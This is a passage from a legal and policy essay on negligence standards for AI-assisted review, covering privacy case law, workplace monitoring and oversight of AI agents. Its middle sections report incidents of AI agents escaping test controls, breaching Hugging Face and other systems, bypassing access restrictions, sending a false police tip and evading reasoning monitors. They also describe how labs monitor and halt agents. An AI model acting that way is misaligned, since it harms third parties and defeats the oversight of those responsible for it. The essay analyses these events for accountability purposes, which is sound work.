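European courts deal with such conflicts through tests of necessity and proportionality. They ask whether a measure serves a legitimate aim and can achieve it, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the remaining intrusion. Cheap AI can count against mass scanning under the necessity test, because it makes narrower methods affordable too. If software let a messaging service investigate every user report within an hour, scanning everyone else's messages would add less benefit.

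The CJEU's judgment in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned French rules on automated analysis of phone and internet customers' traffic and location data. The court treated the analysis itself as a serious interference with the rights of everyone covered, though some people argue that software doesn't invade anyone's privacy until a person sees a flag. Governments could require the analysis only for a limited time, in the face of a serious threat to national security. A person also had to re-examine any positive result before the authorities acted against someone.

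### Watching workers

*Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017) shows how the European Court of Human Rights applies these tests in employment cases. A company recorded an engineer's messages on a work account, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account for personal messages. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy because its judges had not properly considered whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

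In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager noticed months of unexplained losses and hid cameras above the tills for ten days. They recorded staff stealing. The court found no violation, because the employer had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and filmed a small area for a short time. Both companies could easily afford the monitoring, so cost did not decide either case.

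The law forbids some checks on workers. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Another EU law, which governments had to implement by 2 December 2026, bars delivery and ride-hailing apps from processing their workers' private conversations or collecting data about them when they are off duty. In Britain, the Information Commissioner ordered Serco Leisure in 2024 to stop using facial recognition to record staff attendance, because it could have used identity cards.

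The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks British law still has large gaps. Its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), cites evidence of AI flagging workers for disciplinary action "without reasonable cause" and scanning faces in public places without consent. People often do not know that AI is involved, which makes it hard to challenge a mistake. The committee called for a new AI law, a dedicated regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also wants to ban AI that infers emotions, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

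These limits also affect negligence claims. If a customer sues a company for failing to catch a dishonest employee, the company can answer that reading all its employees' private messages would have been unlawful. The standard of care should not include a check that the law forbids. The company would still have to explain why it did not use a lawful check, such as reviewing the transactions the employee had approved.

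### Whose conduct, who sees it and what a mistake costs

Before an institution checks everything, it should ask whose conduct it would be judging, who would see the result, and how a wrong flag would harm the person flagged. The table applies these questions to five reviews.

| Review | Whose conduct it judges | Who sees a flag | What a wrong flag may cost the person | Should the institution check everything? |
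|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's unread X-rays | The hospital's | A radiologist | Another scan and some worry | Yes, if the software works on its patients |
| An insurer's refused claims | The insurer's | Claims staff | Almost nothing | Yes, if follow-up is affordable |
| A bank's payments, for money laundering | Customers' | An analyst, then perhaps the authorities | A frozen account | Only as far as the law and the risk require |
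| Employees' private messages | Employees' | A manager | A job | No, only with good reason and strict limits |
| Private messages, for grooming | Users' | The company, then perhaps the police | A criminal investigation | No, only after a concrete report |

An institution can change some of these answers by designing the review differently. If software warns a salesperson that she has quoted the wrong price, she can correct it before the customer signs, and a wrong warning wastes only a few seconds of her time. If the same warning goes to her manager and counts towards her appraisal, a wrong one could cost her a bonus. Checking every call is much easier to justify when only she sees the warnings.

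Some people are also wrongly flagged more often than others. CADE's *UK human rights committee questions police use of facial recognition on children* cites tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory in which facial recognition wrongly matched Asian and Black people, particularly Black women, significantly more often than other people. In the United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe*, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that fraud software may focus on certain communities because investigators did so in the past.

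An insurer could use much the same software to find claims it wrongly refused and claims customers invented. Low cost is a good reason to check every refusal, since the insurer made those decisions and customers gain when it corrects them. But it should investigate a customer for fraud only if it has some reason to suspect that customer, and a person should examine the evidence before the insurer withholds any money.

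## What should be expected of those who oversee AI systems?

Companies that run AI agents should have software review nearly everything those agents do, soon enough to stop them if something goes wrong. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as running code or filling in web forms. Agents act too fast and too often for people to read every log, but other AI systems can, so "we could not review it all" is becoming a weak excuse here too. Privacy is less of an objection, because a company that reads its agents' logs is mostly checking its own software. But an AI reviewer is harder to trust on another AI's conduct than on an invoice, so the company needs better evidence that the review works.

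### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards so that the tests could measure their full abilities, and that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They accessed five customer datasets there, apparently while looking for the answers to their test, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

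Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the hack with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the hack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Jackson and Ford report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They add that OpenAI missed several chances to notice, beginning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board.

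OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. He was in effect saying that OpenAI had put the probability of harm (P) too low. He did not offer the burden defence, that monitoring would have cost too much. Portsmouth's radiology department made a similar mistake when it trusted junior doctors to read X-rays.

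But monitoring a model this closely is expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new system checks the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing required. Suppose a training run uses $50 million of computing, so monitoring adds $10 million, and that monitoring would prevent 80% of the harm from escapes. OpenAI would owe the monitoring under the Hand formula if the expected harm without it exceeded $12.5 million. A 5% chance of $250 million in harm would reach that threshold. A risk that large is plausible for a model that can break into other companies' systems, but not for one that sorts emails.

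### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

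OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that the suit singles OpenAI out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". No court has ruled on the allegations.

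If other laboratories have the same problem, that is some evidence that it is hard to avoid. But pointing to them is also an appeal to custom, which did not protect the tug owners from liability in *The T.J. Hooper*. A better defence would be that nobody could have expected this kind of intrusion, as in *Blyth*, where the waterworks had no experience of such severe cold. California answers that OpenAI itself had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

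The suit does not claim negligence, so it will not directly settle the standard of care. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. The difference from negligence matters most for the claim that OpenAI misled people, because a company that promises constant oversight and doesn't provide it has made a false statement, however much the oversight would have cost.

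Cost could still matter to the nuisance claim, since California judges weigh the usefulness of the defendant's conduct against the harm it does. But a negligence claim by Hugging Face would be a more direct test. Hugging Face would have to show that monitoring would have caught the attack in time, which the state does not have to show in the same way. Florida's suit against OpenAI includes a negligence claim, according to PPC Land (2026), but it concerns ChatGPT as a product rather than the supervision of experimental models.

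Bonta is asking for court orders, the return of money and profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted each person OpenAI misled, as California courts have done in some consumer cases.

The suit could also strengthen the incentive Arlen described for companies not to look for incidents, since OpenAI could admit to more than 80 losses of control only because someone had counted them. A court can reduce this problem by penalising companies for failing to monitor and for making misleading statements, rather than treating each incident they find as a separate wrong.

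### Searching 481 million transcripts

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It reports three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a task. Anthropic could have done the search sooner, since the transcripts already existed and it took only days.

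The first search also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that these contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In all four cases, Claude was told in the tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

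Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. Reading all 481 million at five minutes each would have taken 20,000 people about a year. Anthropic found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about.

This is the best evidence so far that a laboratory can review its logs on a very large scale, but it is weaker evidence that the review catches everything. The search found all four known incidents again, but a perfect score on only four cases is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 40%. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a search could find them easily and still miss a different kind of incident.

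The first search failed in the same way as the one in Gun's study of company filings. A better model would not have helped, because the model never received part of the record. A company that says it reviews its agents' logs should therefore be able to list every place where its agents run and show which logs the review includes.

### How soon should someone look?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, sorts a further set of cases into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

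Fortune and The Business Times reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was treated as spam, so it apparently did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Whether they were right depends on how much an earlier review would have cost and what it would have prevented. Reading a log costs roughly the same today as in two months, although suppliers often charge less for work that can wait overnight. But the benefit of reading it falls quickly with delay. If detectives had believed the tip and questioned an innocent person within three days, a weekly review would probably have come too late to prevent it, and a monthly one almost certainly would have.

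How often a company should review an agent's logs depends on how soon a mistake could hurt someone and whether anyone could undo it. The company can wait a week to review the logs of an agent with no outside connection. If an agent can write to a police website, software should check each submission before it goes out, because a later review would come too late to prevent harm.

Removing an agent's access may take less work than monitoring the agent. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a precaution that nobody has to remember each time. But some tests need the internet. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had given agents internet access to measure their hacking skills realistically. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of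 runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls.

### What OpenAI says it monitors now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after California sued, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. The Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 covers it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI now trains its most capable models without an internet connection and monitors everything they produce during research. If the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

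One reason OpenAI gives for these controls is that training involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. OpenAI treats this as a reason for automated monitoring, much as the UKJT statement does in its example of the auditor. In another setting, the same fact would be the start of a defence that review is too burdensome.

Before release, OpenAI's staff use new models in their ordinary work, where the models can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. OpenAI says it monitors all of this use. Software also screens the actions of Codex, its coding agent, and sends risky ones back to the employee using it. After release, AI agents and people search for dangerous use across several accounts.

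The monitoring system has already caught one escape. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

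Nearly all of that delay came after detection. OpenAI has since set up a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. The 35 seconds do not include the time someone takes to decide to give the order. A standard of care should cover the whole time from the agent's action to the halt, because a company with excellent detection could still let an attack run all night.

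Even the September response, with an alert after 30 minutes and a halt two and a half hours later, would have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face after three hours instead of about 60. Hugging Face would still have to prove how much of the damage came after that point.

California cannot use the new controls to prove that the old ones were careless. American courts generally exclude evidence of later improvements for that purpose, so that defendants aren't afraid to make them. But if OpenAI argued that monitoring had been impossible in July, the state could probably use the improvements to show that it was possible.

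### Why AI review of AI is weaker evidence of care

Unlike a flagged invoice, an agent's log often can't be checked against a separate document that settles whether something went wrong. The reviewer may also be a model from the same company as the agent, or even the same model, as when Claude reviewed Claude's transcripts. If training gave both the same mistaken standard for what is acceptable, the reviewer may not flag the agent's errors.

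A second reviewer helps less if it has the same blind spots as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of serious incidents. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of serious incidents will get past both. If half of the incidents the first misses are of a kind the second always misses, a little over 5% will. A company should therefore be cautious about multiplying error rates to claim that its layers of review are nearly perfect. A reviewer built by another company may share fewer errors with the first, but someone has to measure whether it does.

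Testing is also harder. An auditor can test how well software checks invoices by slipping in false ones, and an invoice looks the same whether or not anyone is testing the software. But a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model would behave badly elsewhere. OpenAI also reported in November that its newest flagship model was, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

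AI agents are becoming harder to monitor. Reviewers usually look at an agent's actions and its written plans. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood". So a company that tested its monitoring on last year's model can't assume the monitoring works as well on this year's.

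AI review of agents can still be useful, because some misconduct leaves traces that do not depend on interpreting a model's reasoning. An agent that connects to an outside server, for example, produces network records that a simple program can check. The first stage of Anthropic's large search relied on such traces. Courts should give more weight to a review that combines these records with AI reading than to one that relies on a model's opinion of another model's intentions.

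### People who approve everything

The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loan applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much. Under Article 26, businesses that use the systems must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These businesses must also monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months.

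The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. But the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an experimental one that OpenAI did not plan to release, so the Act might not have covered it.

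The word "effectively" in Article 14 matters because a company can put a person in charge of an agent without making anyone safer. Suppose an agent at a retailer proposes 2,000 refunds a day, and an employee has to approve each one in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 14 seconds per refund. Ten of the 2,000 are wrong, and each error costs someone $500. If the employee catches one error every five days, the review saves an average of $100 a day but costs $200 a day in the employee's time.

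By the Hand formula, this employee's review is not a worthwhile precaution. The retailer could pay $100 a day for a second AI system that reads every refund and flags eight of the ten errors, along with 5% of the sound refunds. The employee would then have about 108 refunds to examine and more than four minutes for each. If the employee recognised seven of the eight errors, the review would save $3,500 a day. A retailer that relies on someone clicking "approve" has therefore omitted a precaution that would save an extra $3,400 a day for an extra $100.

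A human overseer may be valuable even if they are no more accurate than the AI. Someone who is refused a benefit by an AI agent may want an official to hear their side and take responsibility for the decision. That is a reason to give the official enough time and authority to change the result, so it doesn't justify a company giving its overseer only 14 seconds.

### Risk estimates in the log

An agent's log may also show that harm was foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang's idea of using an AI system's own risk assessments in the Hand formula becomes more practical with agents. Suppose an agent records that a server probably belongs to another company, estimates a 30% chance that changing a file will disrupt that company's business, and changes it anyway. Its operator will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the disruption.

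The estimate may be wrong, though, so a court should ask how accurate the agent's earlier estimates were. If 10,000 actions that it rated at 1% risk led to about 100 accidents, its figures deserve some weight. If they led to 300, the real risk was three times what it recorded. An operator who had never made this comparison would not know whether the figures were too high or too low.

Using agents' risk estimates as evidence could also make logs less informative. A developer might train its agents to record lower risks or none, and the people monitoring them would lose one of their best sources of warning. A court could discourage this by treating the deliberate removal of risk estimates as a failure of care in itself. It could also give an operator credit if its software stopped the agent whenever the recorded risk passed a reasonable threshold, even if harm occurred below that threshold.

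### What to ask of developers, deployers and regulators

The table lists suggestions for what a reasonable operator would do with four kinds of agent. For the first kind, the operator needs to do little more than review a sample of the agent's work, because a person already decides what to send.

| Agent | Logs to review | Time to detection | How it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts letters that staff edit and send | A sample | Weeks | Staff do not send the letter |
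| Issues small refunds | All | A day | A manager suspends its account |
| Submits forms on other organisations' websites | All, with sensitive forms checked first | Before submission, or within minutes | Software blocks it automatically |
| Experimental model with strong hacking skills | All, along with network records | Minutes | A control outside the agent's reach cuts it off automatically |

Developers of the most capable models can reasonably be expected to meet the standard in the last row. OpenAI says it already monitors all its research use of such models, so it would be hard for it to argue that full coverage is impractical. A smaller developer might find a 20% increase in computing costs much harder to bear, but if its model can attack other people's systems, it should either accept that increase or test the model without any connection to those systems. A developer that can do neither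 should not run the test, much as Lord Reid thought that people should not play cricket where they could not do so safely.

Developers should also let outsiders test their monitoring. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks at OpenAI from 21 July, where they could see the monitoring system's code and instructions and interviewed about a dozen staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that they found "a number of novel vulnerabilities" in the system as it stood before 21 July. Their combined six weeks of work cost very little compared with a fifth of the computing for a training run.

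OpenAI told METR that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked. Outside review is much weaker evidence of care if nobody returns to see whether the repairs worked. Outsiders can also help without finding anything themselves. For example, Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR. According to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI announced on the day of the lawsuit that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. If the public is to rely on these evaluators, they will need the right to publish bad results.

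Deployers, the businesses that use agents built by others, usually cannot inspect a model's internal activity, but they control what the agent may do and can obtain a log of what it did. A dental practice whose agent books appointments should be able to rely on its supplier to monitor for hacking, but it should notice if the agent cancels every appointment on a Tuesday. It should also be able to cut the agent off at once. Blycha and colleagues argue that any responsible director would have this ability. A deployer's duty should grow with the permissions it grants, because it chooses to grant them.

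Regulators have so far been reluctant to set requirements. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help the industry develop good practice, not impose rules, though this practice could later inform formal standards. That approach is sensible while the techniques are changing so fast. But if the laboratories define good practice for themselves, it may include only what they already do.

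OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Because this proposal comes from a developer, a regulator could more easily adopt it and specify some of the contents. The most useful item would be a list of the models and logs that the developer does not monitor, with the reason for each. Such a list might have drawn attention to the unmonitored OpenAI model before July, just as a regular review of exclusions would have drawn attention to the payments that TD Bank ignored.

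Regulators should also define what counts as an incident and when the reporting period starts. The counts of more than 80 incidents and 27 disclosures may partly reflect different ideas of what was serious enough to publish. Under the AI Act, companies have 15 days to report most serious incidents involving high-risk systems, counted from when they become aware of them, so a company that reads its logs late can report late without breaking the limit. If companies also had to report how long each incident went unnoticed, regulators could see which companies were slow to check.

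## Who should set the new standard, and who should bear it?

Regulators are best placed to decide when large institutions must use AI review, because they can compare many institutions and can limit checking as well as require it. Courts should handle the cases that regulators leave open. Whoever sets the standard, the hospital or firm should bear it rather than the employee who reads the flags, because only the institution decides what software to buy and how many readers to hire.

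### Five bodies that could raise the standard

| Body | Speed | What it can learn | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Years after the harm | One case in detail | Overlooking people who are not in court |
| Regulators | A year or more per rule | Results from many institutions | A slow timetable that protects laggards |
| Professional bodies | Months | How their members work | Vague guidance |
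| Insurers | Each annual renewal | The claims they pay | Asking for whatever is easy to verify |
| Legislatures | Often years | Evidence from anyone they call | Protection that is hard to undo |

A court can raise the standard only if someone sues and does not settle. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her teenage son's death. A federal judge let her main claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties had settled by January 2026. Hurwitz and Lu point out that early settlements like this one may change how companies behave while producing few precedents.

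Courts can also misjudge a precaution that harms other people. Perry (2024) argues that the usual Hand formula counts what a precaution costs the defendant but not the harm it does to others, such as a customer whose account a bank wrongly freezes. The court in *Cooley*, the power-line case, did count such harm. Aubrecht (2025) adds that negligence law focuses more on care that defendants failed to take than on excessive care. One remedy Aubrecht considers is regulation that requires care only up to the point where another dollar spent on it prevents a dollar of harm.

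American car safety rules show how a regulator can set a standard in advance. In 1984 the Department of Transportation told manufacturers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts to 10% of their 1987 cars, and to more cars each year after that. It let them choose the device, partly so that everyone could learn which worked best. Alexis Geier was badly injured when her 1987 Honda hit a tree, and she sued Honda for not fitting an airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected her claim by five votes to four, because a duty to fit airbags would have conflicted with the department's gradual plan. The plan gave the industry time to learn, but it also protected Honda from a claim that a jury might have upheld.

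Professional bodies can publish guidance quickly, but it often settles little. In August the Pharmacists' Defence Association, which represents pharmacists in legal disputes, issued AI guidance meant neither to promote nor to discourage the technology (Marshall, 2026, *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance*). In September several British health regulators committed to writing "high-level principles" (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations*). A week later Marshall (2026) complained in *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies* that health professionals were still unclear about their responsibilities after 18 months and several sets of guidance. The UKJT statement relies on professional guidance to decide when failing to use AI is negligent, so vague guidance leaves the standard close to what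 most professionals already do.

Insurers can change practice faster by making a precaution a condition of cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer. The company had declared that it used multi-factor authentication, a second login step such as a code sent to a phone. After a ransomware attack, Travelers said the extra step had protected only the firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could also ask a hospital whether it uses AI review, but would find it harder to check that anyone reads what the AI flags. Insurers also save money only on claims that people bring, so they have little reason to require checks for errors that customers would never discover.

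The price of insurance also affects how high the standard should be. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, notes that insurers often add 30% to 40% to cover their costs and profit, and argues that this justifies a higher standard of care in negligence. In the earlier example of 95,000 unread files, the AI review cost $239,300, more than the $192,000 of loss it prevented. But if customers had to pay $1.35 to insure against each dollar of expected loss, preventing that loss would be worth about $259,000 to them, and the institution would owe the review.

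A legislature can settle the question, but its answer may be hard to reverse. Michigan passed a law in 1995 that protected drug makers from most injury claims if the federal regulator had approved the drug. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), and legislators did not repeal it until 2023.

### Will following a standard protect an institution?

Many institutions would like a published standard for AI review to serve as a safe harbour, so that anyone who followed it could not be found negligent. Hurwitz and Lu predict that American courts will instead use early AI standards mainly as evidence, because organisations are writing them without the years of accidents and experience that usually precede engineering standards.

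An expert witness might use the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US government's standards institute, to explain how a competent bank supervises its software. A claimant might use a standard published in 2027 to show that a check was feasible in 2026, though not that every careful bank was already doing it. An institution's own rules can also help or hurt it. If a bank's policy says an analyst will read each flag within two days, following it is evidence of care and ignoring it may be evidence of negligence.

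The EU's AI Act gives standards more weight. If a high-risk system meets the official European standards, the Act presumes that it complies with the requirements those standards cover. But as Hurwitz and Lu note, this presumption concerns compliance with the Act, and each country's law determines what it means for negligence.

Hurwitz and Lu base their prediction on a fairly small set of reported cases, mostly about older technologies, and a legislature could override it, as Michigan's did for drugs. Still, courts have good reason to be cautious. An institution can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, by showing that it has a sound process, but the certificate does not show how many errors the institution's software misses.

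### When a court cannot tell what adoption would have cost

A court can usually find out what AI review costs per file, but it will have much more trouble verifying what an institution would have spent to fit the software into its systems and retrain its staff. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2013), in *Innovative Negligence Rules*, studied what a court should do when it can see which technology a defendant used but not what adopting a new one would have cost.

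The published version, *Innovative negligence rules* (2014), concludes that the standard of care should be biased upwards if the new technology reduces expected harm and downwards if it increases it. This is because an institution that meets the standard does not pay for the accidents that still happen. If it adopts a technology that prevents some of them, it pays for the technology while its customers get the benefit, so too few institutions adopt it. A higher standard can correct this only if it applies to institutions that keep the old method. Demanding more from those that buy AI would discourage them from buying it.

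Suppose AI review in the 95,000-file example costs $239,300 a year and prevents $960,000 of loss, as before, but also has internal costs that no court can verify. An institution with internal costs of $100,000 should adopt it, and one with costs of $1 million should not. A court that cannot tell them apart could instead require institutions without AI to read 10,000 more files by hand, at a cost of $400,000. The first institution would then switch to AI, which costs it $339,300 in total, and the second would read the extra files.

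The extra reading would prevent only about $126,000 of loss, so the second institution would waste about $274,000 a year. A court should therefore use this remedy sparingly, especially against small institutions, whose internal costs per file are likely to be highest.

Whether courts should bias the standard upwards or downwards also depends on how institutions use AI. If AI reads files that nobody read before, it reduces expected harm, and courts should be stricter with institutions that leave such files unread. But an institution that replaces competent readers with AI to save on wages may let more errors through. Courts should then bias the standard downwards for institutions that keep their readers, so that the law does not push them into a cheaper but worse method.

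Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni also recommend that courts base the standard mainly on safety achieved, not on money spent. A bank that catches 80% of errors with redesigned forms would be more likely to meet the standard than one that catches 15% with an expensive AI system. But they recommend replacing negligence with strict liability if the party that causes the harm could adopt a technology that reduces it.

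### Making the institution pay for every error

Under strict liability, the institution pays for the harm its errors cause, however careful it was, and decides for itself how much to check. In the 95,000-file example, it would pay $1.2 million a year if it left the files unread. With AI review and follow-up, it would pay $479,300, of which $239,300 is for the review and $240,000 is for the remaining errors. It would therefore choose the review, and no court would have to estimate a false alarm rate. It would also account for its internal costs, which it knows.

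Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. Nobody has to decide how carefully either bank should have screened the payment. *Accident Liability with Rank Dependent Expected Utility* makes the general point that strict liability should be cheaper to administer, because a court only has to verify causation. Some of that saving would disappear if many more people claimed.

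Under strict liability, an institution still has an incentive to leave errors undiscovered, because it pays only the customers who find out and claim. The rule also doesn't cover the harm of false alarms unless customers can claim for that too. For example, a bank that pays for every fraud but not for delaying honest payments will delay too many honest payments.

Another drawback is that institutions may stop providing a useful service, such as a village clinic's X-rays. Henderson (2016) notes that strict liability discourages an activity however carefully people do it.

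Society may also learn less about a new technology under strict liability. *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) presents a theoretical model with two periods, in which nobody knows at first whether the technology is dangerous. If enough people use it in the first period, everyone finds out before the second. Under strict liability, early users pay for any harm but receive nothing for the information they provide, so too few may try it. A negligence rule can do better because careful users do not pay for harm, and the regulator can set the required care high enough to keep out those who would gain little.

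For AI review, this objection applies mainly to harm the software does, such as freezing the wrong account. Strict liability for errors an institution misses would encourage it to try the software. Models of other technologies also give mixed results. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) found that strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers led to better safety research and faster adoption of self-driving cars. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* found that the better rule depended on the type of innovation and how the regulator behaved.

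The hardest problem with strict liability is deciding which harms an institution is responsible for. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the error is plainly its own. But a hospital that misses a tumour did not cause it, and it would be unreasonable to make the hospital pay for every cancer that any reader might have spotted. A court would have to ask what the hospital should have found, so it would again need a standard of care. Strict liability therefore suits errors in an institution's own payments and decisions better than failures to detect disease or crime.

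### The employee at the end of the chain

A higher standard could fall on the wrong person. In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) compare a doctor who works with AI to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. The doctor takes the blame for the software's mistakes without having chosen it or being able to see how it works. They describe a similar problem in many Tesla crashes, in which Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact.

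Doctors are also the easiest people to sue. A patient needs less evidence to sue a doctor than to sue the software company under British product liability law, which requires proof that the product was defective. Software sold without hardware may not even count as a product under that law. When a patient sues the doctor, the hospital usually pays, because employers are vicariously liable for their employees' wrongdoing, but only after a finding that the doctor was at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that this still harms the doctor personally and professionally, and gives the software company little reason to improve its system.

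Some health professionals already worry about being held liable. In October, a director of the Pharmacists' Defence Association warned that pharmacists could become "liability sinks" while AI regulation was at an early stage (Bone (2026), in *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*). Clinicians interviewed for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* worried about being sued if they did not act on a risk score quickly enough. One imagined being off sick for a few days while a flagged patient died. Another thought the liability would be lighter if a whole care team could see the score.

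Employees who approve decisions in bulk are especially exposed. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites reports that doctors at the American insurer Cigna used a system that let them refuse claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one employee could clear the 4,795 flagged files in the earlier example in about an hour and a half. The employee's name would be on every decision, although the institution would have made the most important choice, which was to have files cleared this way.

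English law has a better option in the non-delegable duty, which keeps an institution responsible for work it hands to others. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UKJT's view that an NHS trust could similarly be liable for a fault in an outside company's diagnostic tool, even if it had taken all reasonable steps. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

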